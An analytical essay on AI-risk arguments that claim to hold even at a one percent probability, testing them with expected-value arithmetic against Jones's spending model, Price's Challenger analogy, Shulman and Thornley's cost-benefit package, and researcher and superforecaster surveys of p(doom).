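# "Even if the chance is only one percent": arguments about AI risk and benefit that claim to survive heavy discounting

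## The form of the argument

Nobody can measure the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, or the probability that it will bring the cures and the wealth its developers hope for. People who argue about AI policy have to use such probabilities anyway, and they know that their listeners will doubt them. A common way to meet the doubt is to grant it in advance. The speaker gives an estimate, or hints at one, and adds that the conclusion would stand even if the true figure were much less favourable, often as low as one percent. A cut of this kind, which a listener makes because he or she doubts the claim, is a discount. (Economists also use the word for giving less weight to future years. That practice is time discounting, and it is a different matter.)

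The best-known example on the side of caution comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported his view that extinction, or the destruction of democracies, would be so bad that the risk would be unacceptable "even if there was only a 1% chance" of it. Bengio made much the same argument in April 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He conceded that nobody can guarantee that the AI companies' present safety methods will fail, but a 1 percent chance of "something going really, really bad" was still too much for him, so he thought researchers should try several technical approaches at once. Later in the conversation, in the highlights published by the host, Rob Wiblin, the risk becomes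 "a 1% chance that we all die", and the conclusion is that Bengio's own research programme deserves a try.

People who want AI sooner argue in the same way. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, holds that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the chance. But he would refuse a ten-year delay even if it lowered the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, which is more than he believes it would. His reason is that nearly a billion people would die in that time of diseases and ageing that AI-driven medicine might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* goes much further. In its simple model, launching an AI far beyond human ability raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the risk of annihilation is below 97 percent.

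Bengio lets the listener lower the chance of disaster, and Barnett lets the listener raise the amount of safety that delay would provide. Both accept a less favorable number and keep their conclusion. The size of the concession depends on the listener's starting estimate. Bengio's one percent is a tenfold discount for someone who thinks catastrophe is 10 percent likely, and a fiftyfold discount for someone who thinks it is 50 percent likely.

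### Probability, expected value and a smoke alarm

The arithmetic behind such claims is easiest to follow for events that have been counted, such as home fires. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, estimates that American fire departments responded to 355,400 home fires a year between 2012 and 2016. The country had roughly 125 million households, so a household's chance of having a reported fire in a given year was about 1 in 350.

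Homes without a working smoke alarm had 12.3 deaths for every 1,000 reported fires, and homes with one had 5.7. These rates are close to conditional probabilities, which are probabilities of one thing (here, a death) given that others are true (a fire, and the state of the alarm). They aren't exact probabilities because one fire can kill several people. Multiplying each rate by the yearly chance of a fire, 1 in 350, gives the overall risk to a household. This comes to about one death a year for every 28,000 homes without a working alarm and about one for every 61,000 homes with one, if both kinds of home catch fire equally often.

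Figures like these are expected values, calculated by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. No single household suffers a 28,000th of a death, but a city with 28,000 unprotected homes should expect about one death a year, which it can weigh against the price of 28,000 alarms.

The death rate without an alarm is the baseline risk, meaning the probability of the disaster if nobody takes the action in question. The alarm removes about 54 percent of that risk, so the difference it makes is roughly one death a year for every 53,000 homes. Quoting the baseline risk as the alarm's benefit nearly doubles the true figure. Even the 54 percent is open to doubt. Ahrens points out that monitored alarm systems often summon the fire department to very small fires. These fires raise the fire count for homes with alarms and lower their deaths per fire, whether or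 not the alarms saved anybody. The share of a risk that an action removes is often harder to establish than the risk itself, and here it is uncertain even with hundreds of thousands of fires a year to learn from.

### The inequality and the margin

Acting against a risk is worth it, on this way of reckoning, when

p × r × V > C

where p is the baseline risk, r the share of it that the action removes, V what is at stake, and C the cost of acting. The product p × r is the difference made. V and C have to be in the same units, whether dollars or lives.

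American negligence law has had a similar rule since the 1940s, when Judge Learned Hand decided *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* According to *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, the test finds a defendant negligent if she failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have avoided. In symbols, she is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of injury, and L is the size of the loss. The formula is slightly less precise than the verbal test, because P × L is the total expected harm, which equals the harm avoided only if the precaution works perfectly. Including r corrects for this.

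Dividing one side of the inequality by the other gives the margin, prV/C, which is the factor by which one can divide the estimate before the action stops being worth its cost. An argument that survives heavy discounting is one with a large margin. No other feature of the argument, such as the speaker's eminence or the horror of the outcome, can make up for a small margin.

Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing in the next ten years and doing $10 billion of damage. Reinforcing it would cost $2 million and halve the chance of failure. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $50 million, which is 25 times the cost. A councillor who thinks the engineer exaggerates tenfold should still vote for the work, because the expected benefit would be $5 million. But the councillor should vote against it if they think the exaggeration is a hundredfold, because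 the expected benefit would then be only $500,000.

Two features of the dam example also apply to AI. First, all the doubts reduce the same margin. A councillor who divides the chance of failure by ten, and also thinks that reinforcement would work only a fifth as well as promised, has divided the estimate by fifty. The case then fails, although neither doubt alone would have defeated it. Second, the margin depends on the action proposed. If the only remedy were to rebuild the dam for $100 million, with the same risk and the same effect on that risk, the margin would be one half, and the proposal would fail even without any discounting.

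Barnett's two examples fit the inequality fairly well. He puts the lives at stake at eight billion. A decade's delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would avoid 80 million expected deaths but result in nearly a billion, so the margin for delaying is about 0.08. He also says he would gladly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten points. That would avoid 800 million expected deaths and result in perhaps 100 million, a margin of 8. On these figures, a delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 1.25 percentage points for each year it lasts, and the dispute is over whether any real delay would do so.

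Barnett's refusal of the ten-year delay also has a margin, about 12, which is the inverse of the same fraction. That margin assumes AI would save nearly everybody who would otherwise die in the decade. If AI saved only a tenth of them, the delay would cause 100 million deaths and prevent 80 million, so Barnett would still be right, but only just. If it saved a hundredth, the delay would prevent eight times as many deaths as it caused, and he would be wrong. These figures leave out people not yet born because Barnett thinks an AI that destroyed humanity could go on to build its own civilisation, so the loss would fall on the present generation. A reader who rejects this reasoning will use a much larger V.

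Bengio's sentence, by contrast, gives a p and implies a V, but contains no r or C. Those enter only with the conclusion he draws from it, which in the interview is that the risk justifies a large research effort. That effort would cost little relative to the problem. His research organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, and by Wiblin's summary it would need billions to build a full-scale version of its design. Billions of dollars is little compared with even a small part of a 1 percent chance that everybody dies; the economist Charles Jones has built a model of how much a society should be willing to spend on that. A ten-year halt is harder to justify from the same figure, because Bengio's one percent is a baseline risk, while Barnett's percentage point is the amount by which a halt would reduce the risk. A halt would reduce a 1 percent risk by a full percentage point only if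 it removed the danger entirely. One can therefore consistently agree with Bengio that a 1 percent risk justifies a large research effort and with Barnett that it does not justify a lost decade.

### Big bang, low bar

The most careful defence of taking small probabilities seriously in this debate comes from Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI and extinction as fearmongering. Price's principle is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks this is obvious, but that well-qualified people still forget it because it lacks a slogan, which the title is meant to supply.

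His main illustration is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, the elastic seals in the booster rockets. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that launching in such cold was too dangerous. One NASA manager responded, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who surveyed NASA's engineers for an appendix to the commission's report, found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

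The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand. An argument for more caution that started from the engineers' number would need a margin of more than a thousand to persuade somebody who believed the managers' number, and few arguments have that. But both figures concern launches in general, so the decision on the eve of the launch did not really depend on either. Boisjoly was warning about the probability of failure given a freezing launch, which was presumably a good deal higher. The remedy was also unusually good, since waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of that danger and required only a delay. With r close to one and C small, the case for waiting was strong on almost any honest estimate of p.

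Price then turns to AI, where the possible loss is eight billion people rather than a crew of seven, and looks for a stricter standard than the shuttle's. He uses commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the species.

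This applies the principle too broadly. Rearranging the inequality shows that an action is worth taking when p is greater than C/(r × V). That threshold falls as V rises, as Price holds, but it also rises with C. When the action is to commission a study or listen to the engineers, C is so small that a very low probability is enough, and Price seems plainly right about that. In most of his essay he asks for no more than this. He wants *Nature* to stop dismissing the concern, and he wants researchers on near-term and long-term risks to work together. A level of *acceptable* risk is different, because it depends on what people get in return and on what it would cost to be safer. If the size of the loss alone set the standard, the acceptable probability of a disaster threatening eight billion people would be tens of millions of times lower than for an airliner with 200 aboard, and no large undertaking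 could ever show that it met that standard.

The same problem arises with one of Price's own sources, the philosopher Heather Douglas, whom he quotes on how institutions treat error. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that in the AI debate the burden of proof falls on those who would set the danger aside. But hospitals and courts treat error differently because someone has considered the harm of being wrong in *both* directions, and Barnett's claim of a billion deaths concerns the direction Price leaves out. That claim may well be exaggerated, but it needs an answer before the burden of proof can settle whether to delay AI, as opposed to whether to study it.

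Price replies to two other objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that nobody had large statistical trials for *Challenger* either, and that when doing nothing is itself a choice, rough expert judgement is all there is to go on. The second is the worry about Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to require a real sacrifice. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny, a reply that depends on how reliable those probabilities are.

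### Where the form can fail

An argument of this kind can fail in four places, and speakers most often leave out the downsides of acting. Calling a risk "unacceptable" judges only the risk. Nobody can calculate how far an action's benefits outweigh its downsides until someone specifies the action and those downsides.

One percent sounds like a concession, and it is one if the speaker believes the probability is 20 percent. But it is also a round number, and the true figure could still be a hundred times lower, however cautious one percent sounds.

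Many published estimates are made by splitting the catastrophe into parts, giving each part a probability and combining the probabilities. If a catastrophe requires five independent conditions, each with a 50 percent chance of holding, its probability is about 3 percent. If there are instead five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 50 percent chance of occurring and any one of them sufficient, the probability is about 97 percent. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of every part and still reach opposite conclusions, because one treats the parts as conditions that must all hold and the other treats them as separate routes to catastrophe.

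The remaining weakness is that those sums treat the assumptions as independent, when they can be linked. Somebody may describe five routes to catastrophe and say that the conclusion holds even if four of them are wrong. That is reassuring only if the routes can fail separately. If all five require AI systems to pursue long-term goals of their own, anyone who doubts that they will has reason to doubt all five routes.

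## How much discounting an argument survives

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) provides every number needed to calculate how much the argument for spending on AI safety can be discounted before it fails.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million, based largely on how people treat small risks. A worker who wants an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is implicitly valuing his or her life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. American gross domestic product (GDP) is about $85,000 a head, so the country should be willing to give up more than a year's output to eliminate a 1 percent risk. Jones considers 1 percent conservative compared with surveys of AI researchers. If the danger falls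 sometime in the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year might be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the justified response is economically large "even if the probability is 1%".

He also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

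In the inequality's notation, the $100,000 is p × V, which leaves out r. The calculation also extends the official value from risks of 1 in 10,000 to a risk a hundred times larger. This matters because people who have already given up a large part of their income feel the loss of each further dollar more. Jones's full model allows for both problems.

### The model

A representative American decides how much income to give up in order to lower a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a fixed period. Spending lowers the risk along a curve:

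δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the amount spent, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the danger is ten years away and future generations are given no weight. The risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The first year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a second lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

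The person in the model is 40 years old and has about 40 years left, 30 of which remain when the danger arrives. Those 30 years are worth $7.5 million, or about 120 times a year's consumption after time discounting at 1 percent a year. Spending can remove half of the 1 percent risk, and 120 times 0.5 percent is 0.6, so the person would pay 60 percent of a year's income to remove that half.

The best budget is the one at which the next dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. Jones puts this budget at 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP.

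Other single changes reduce the budget by similar amounts. It falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part, and to 8.3 percent if a life is worth $5 million. Giving some weight to one future generation, equal in size to the present one, raises it to 29.5 percent. The budget doesn't drop below 5 percent of GDP in any of these cases, so the conclusion looks very sturdy.

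### When the best budget is zero

It looks sturdy partly because the cuts are small. None of them divides a parameter by more than two and a half. Jones also derives the condition under which a society should spend nothing at all, and this gives a better measure of how much doubt the argument can take:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is the willingness to pay, which was 0.6. The product is the margin on the first dollar. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either, because each one achieves less than the one before.

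With the baseline numbers, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. This is approximate because it treats the first dollar as no more effective than the average dollar in the first year's GDP. The exact expression replaces ξ, which is 0.5, with −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.69, and this raises the margin to about 4.2.

The argument survives a threefold discount with some margin, but not a fivefold one. Jones notes in his August 2025 slides that dividing the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness by five is enough to make the best budget zero. On this model, a reader who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the baseline, should spend nothing.

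Few sceptics doubt only one thing, however, and as with the dam, every doubt cuts the same margin. Solving the model's equation for combined cuts shows how fast the budget disappears:

| Assumptions halved | Margin on the first dollar | Best budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 15.8% |
| Risk | 2.1 | 8.3% |
| Risk and removable share | 1.06 | 0.6% |
| Risk, removable share and effectiveness | 0.44 | 0 |

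(By the approximate formula, the three halvings reduce the margin from 3 to 0.375, with the same result.) Each halving is a mild disagreement, well within the range of informed opinion. Any one of them alone would leave a budget of at least 8 percent of GDP, but all three together would leave nothing. Testing assumptions one at a time therefore shows very little about how an argument holds up when someone doubts several of them.

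Jones does vary them together, in 10 million simulations. Each run draws a risk between 0 and 2 percent, a removable share of that risk between 0 and 100 percent, an effectiveness between 0 and 99 percent, a value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and a period of 5 to 20 years. The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When he raises the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average budget rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with a budget of zero drops to about 13 percent.

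The simulations represent a person who is unsure of the estimates but thinks they are about right on average, whereas a sceptic thinks they are too high. The ranges are centred on or near the baseline values, so for every run with a risk of 0.5 percent there is another with 1.5 percent, and only one run in twenty has a risk below 0.1 percent. Each run also draws its parameters independently, although someone who doubts one estimate tends to doubt others. Finally, the simulations average 10 million budgets, each the best for a world whose parameters are already known. A government has to set one budget without knowing those parameters, so the average does not tell it what to choose.

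### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The model's budgets are also hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person at present incomes. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. A line in Jones's slides has the same discrepancy. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a reduction worth $25,000 a person.

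The cause is a mismatch of units. In the equation, every year's spending reduces the risk, so spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years has the effect of spending about 1.6 years' GDP. But this effect is compared with only one year's sacrifice, because the value of life is measured in years of consumption while the whole decade is treated as one period. Calculating with those units reproduces the published results, including the 15.8 percent.

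Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. For a risk of 1 percent, the margin on the first dollar is 0.42, and the best budget is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high. On the baseline assumptions, therefore, the argument fails even without discounting.

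This shows how much depends on what the first few billion dollars can do, not that the world spends enough on AI safety. For the whole American population, removing a 1 percent risk is worth about $34 trillion. A one-off $100 billion would therefore pay for itself if it removed one part in 340 of that risk, or 0.003 of a percentage point. On the baseline curve it removes only about 0.001 of a point, because the curve assumes that even a full year's GDP would achieve rather little. If $100 billion well spent would instead remove a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be 34 times the cost. The sum is far larger than anything yet tried. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten), estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. In his slides, Jones calls a budget of $100 billion straightforward to justify.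 He may well be right, but only under a much more hopeful assumption about early spending than the one in his baseline.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve relating spending to risk. For a quick estimate, Jones uses a different rule, under which a 1 percent increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. With a 1 percent risk, this gives a budget of 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.18 percent if one counts the cost in all ten years, which is still more than $50 billion a year. The first dollars lower the risk so much under this rule that the best budget never reaches zero. Dividing the risk by ten divides the budget by roughly ten, whereas under the first curve the argument for spending fails once the discount passes a certain point. Nobody has the data to tell which curve is nearer the truth, because nobody has yet measured how much any sum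 of money has lowered the risk of extinction.

### Paying to remove very small risks

Some economists have found that people should pay large sums even for risks far below 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who can buy certainty. They ask what share of its consumption humanity should give up, every year for ever, to turn a dangerous AI into one that is sure to stay safe. (By doom they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment.)

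In one of their cases, there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills everybody as soon as it takes control, and a further 1 percent chance that a system that started out well goes wrong and kills everybody fifty years later. The planner would give up at least 12 percent of consumption to avoid these risks, and about 25 percent if time discounting is 3 percent a year and AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. In another case, the yearly risk of extinction rises towards a maximum of one in a million, and the planner would still give up about 1 percent of consumption.

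These payments are so large because of V. An economy expanding by 30 percent a year for a century grows to about 250 billion times its original size, and Growiec and Prettner assume in these cases that each doubling of consumption adds as much to wellbeing as the last. The planner pays to protect that future, so the payment depends heavily on how much the future is worth today. For the one-in-a-million risk, it ranges from 0.2 percent of consumption, with slow growth and heavy time discounting, to 86 percent, with fast growth and very little discounting.

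All these prices are for removing the danger completely, so r equals one in the inequality. No real programme of safety research is guaranteed to do that. If the best available programme would remove a hundredth of the danger, then for small risks the planner should pay about a hundredth as much. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their figures support the view that safety would be worth a great deal if it could be bought, but setting a budget also requires an estimate of how effective the spending would be, which they don't give.

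They also calculate the largest risk the planner would accept for faster growth. With a realistic aversion to risk, 3 percent time discounting and 30 percent growth, the planner would refuse to build the AI if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28 percent. The limit is this low largely because people in the model are already so well off. The published tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing to them. Under the utility function behind the 0.28 percent, such people already have more than 99 percent of the greatest wellbeing that any amount of consumption could provide, so faster growth would add too little to justify more than a very small risk.

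An earlier paper by the same economists, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), finds that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because having children can partly make up for a parent's own death but not for extinction. Impatient people care less about the future that a safety programme would protect, so a higher p can go with a lower V. Doubling the estimate of the danger therefore need not double the margin.

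### Leaving future generations out

Defenders of safety spending could avoid many of these difficulties by making V much larger. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who might otherwise have lived, perhaps trillions of people, almost any discount leaves a large margin. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, advise against basing public policy on this argument. Many citizens don't accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. The argument also implies that governments should impose extreme burdens on people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk, and a democratic government that tried this would soon lose its support.

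They argue instead from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They expect their package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

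A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, and they apply a time discount of 7 percent a year, the highest rate in official guidance. That leaves $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost.

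The margin of 1.6 is small because it already includes several discounts made together. The paper's own estimate is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points, not 0.1. With that figure, the official central value of $11.8 million a life, and time discounting at 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion and the margin is 20. Moving from the paper's central case to its cautious one divides the benefit by about twelve, and the package still passes. Changing the assumptions together tests the argument much better than changing them one at a time.

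The argument's weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support mainly with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a direct judgement about how much the package would help, and a critic can reject it while accepting that the dangers are real. If the package lowered the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, the margin would be 0.8, using their central values for everything else.

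The result also supports spending on AI less than it appears to, because most of the money goes to defence against pandemics, including a network that would test waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the $400 billion, and the calculation doesn't estimate their effect separately. Shulman and Thornley observe that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, whose frequency can be estimated from history. They give no such second justification for the spending on AI.

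Governments have so far valued protection against extinction at far less than the official rate. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, calculates the value of life implied by American spending on asteroid defence. NASA showed in 2022 that it could push an asteroid off its path. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about 4,000 expected lives, at roughly $750,000 each, or a tenth of the $7.5 million comparable with Jones's figure. If Jones had used the lower value, even his published margin of 3 would have fallen to 0.3.

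Low spending in the past doesn't prove that the lower value is correct. Chevalier suggests that the public may be bad at judging very small probabilities, and that countries may leave the expense to one another. An American asteroid programme also protects Europe and Asia, as would an American success in AI safety. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore find a smaller margin than all governments would together. A remedy that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail Shulman and Thornley's cautious test for the United States alone, but would pass for a group of countries that shared the bill.

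### Cheaper ways of saving lives

Passing a cost-benefit test shows that an action is better than leaving the money unspent, but the same money might do more good elsewhere. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post raised this objection to Jones, pointing out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, about 1/2,000 of the official value of an American life. Impatient_Longtermist accepted the point but replied that Jones was writing for governments, which use the official value and count mainly the lives of their own citizens.

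That reply settles which test an American agency should apply, but it doesn't help someone who can spend the money anywhere and counts all lives equally. For that person, the cost C in the inequality is the good the money would have done in its best other use, and the margin can shrink greatly. Shulman and Thornley's package includes $10 billion for AI. At $10 million a life, and counting only Americans, that spending breaks even if it saves 1,000 expected lives, which requires cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.0003 percentage points. To match charities that save a life for $5,000, it would have to save two million expected lives. Even counting the whole world's population, that requires cutting the risk by 0.025 points, about 85 times as much.

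A fall of 0.025 percentage points is one-fortieth of a 1 percent risk. Some people who work on AI safety would consider that an easy target for $10 billion, so for them the argument survives the comparison. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would have to believe that the same money could remove a quarter of it, which is a much bolder claim.

The comparison with charities depends on the size of the budget. The whole $400 billion package would save an expected five million lives worldwide on the cautious estimate, at $80,000 each, and 25 million on the paper's central one, at $16,000 each. Both figures are well above the charities' $5,000. But to spend $400 billion at $5,000 a life, the charities would have to save 80 million people, more than die worldwide in a year from all causes, and they would run out of opportunities at that cost long before then. Their low cost is therefore a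 serious objection to spending the next million dollars on AI safety, but a weaker one to a programme on the scale of a national budget.

Governments also have cheaper options at home. American analysts of medical treatment often use a threshold of $50,000 for each year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley consider this threshold arbitrary and outdated, and calculate that at $100,000 a year their package is worth at least $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, it would be worth about half its cost on the same cautious assumptions. They believe many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost, which is plausible because a package can include both excellent and poor measures. A government deciding where to start should want to know how far each measure's value exceeds its cost.

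Safety can also require giving up more than money. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect the development of AI itself, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate item. If a measure delays useful AI, C should include the delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this tradeoff directly by asking whether an AI company should take the computing power for safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable systems.

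Safety spending may also do harm. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and said that many people in the field accuse others in it of making the danger worse. Jones's simulations allow for safety work that achieves nothing, but not for work that raises the risk. If a tenth of a budget went to projects that raised the risk as much as the same sum lowered it elsewhere, the net benefit would fall by a fifth. If half of the budget did, there would be no net benefit, whatever the initial risk.

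## Whether one percent is a cautious figure

Jones calls a 1 percent risk conservative because AI researchers give higher figures in surveys. These figures are informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as "a best guess", so whether one percent is cautious depends on whose guess it is compared with.

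### Asking AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023. It covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each researcher who was asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" saw one of three versions of the question.

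| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median is twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency, probably because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. Other answers depended even more on the wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance that they could do every *occupation* until 2116.

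How cautious one percent is also depends on the choice of average. In the first version of the question, a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up to about 16 percent, while the median is about 5 percent. Expected harm rises in proportion to the probability, so a government that gave every respondent's opinion equal weight should use the mean. One percent is then a sixteenfold discount, compared with fivefold from the median.

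Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of self-selection. It put a version of the first question to an audience at Harvard, whose average answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The paper attributes the gap between this figure and the survey's partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI.

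### Superforecasters against experts

One percent looks less cautious beside the estimates of people who forecast as a hobby or a profession. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe how the two sides spent four months explaining their forecasts and trying to persuade each other. A correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded after the event, so the organisers rewarded long-range forecasters for predicting the other participants' answers.

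*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists the median forecasts. Extinction here means a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI causes, by | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
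| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |

For extinction by 2100, one percent is a third of the experts' figure but more than double the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2050, it is only slightly below the experts' figure and about 33 times the superforecasters'. The date matters for Jones's model because the danger in it arrives after ten years. Replacing his 1 percent with the superforecasters' 0.03 percent cuts the published margin on the first dollar from 4.2 to about 0.13 and reduces the best budget to zero.

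Four months of argument hardly moved either side. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. They suspect that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. A smaller follow-up with 22 people did no better at finding a common starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent.

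The definition of catastrophe can change the figures as much as opinions do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study of 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. That study counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while the tournament's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. Anyone who discounts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 1 percent therefore needs to know which definition the estimate uses.

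### How the forecasters did on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had assigned a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three benchmark tests of language models, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual results, and experts 24.6 percent.

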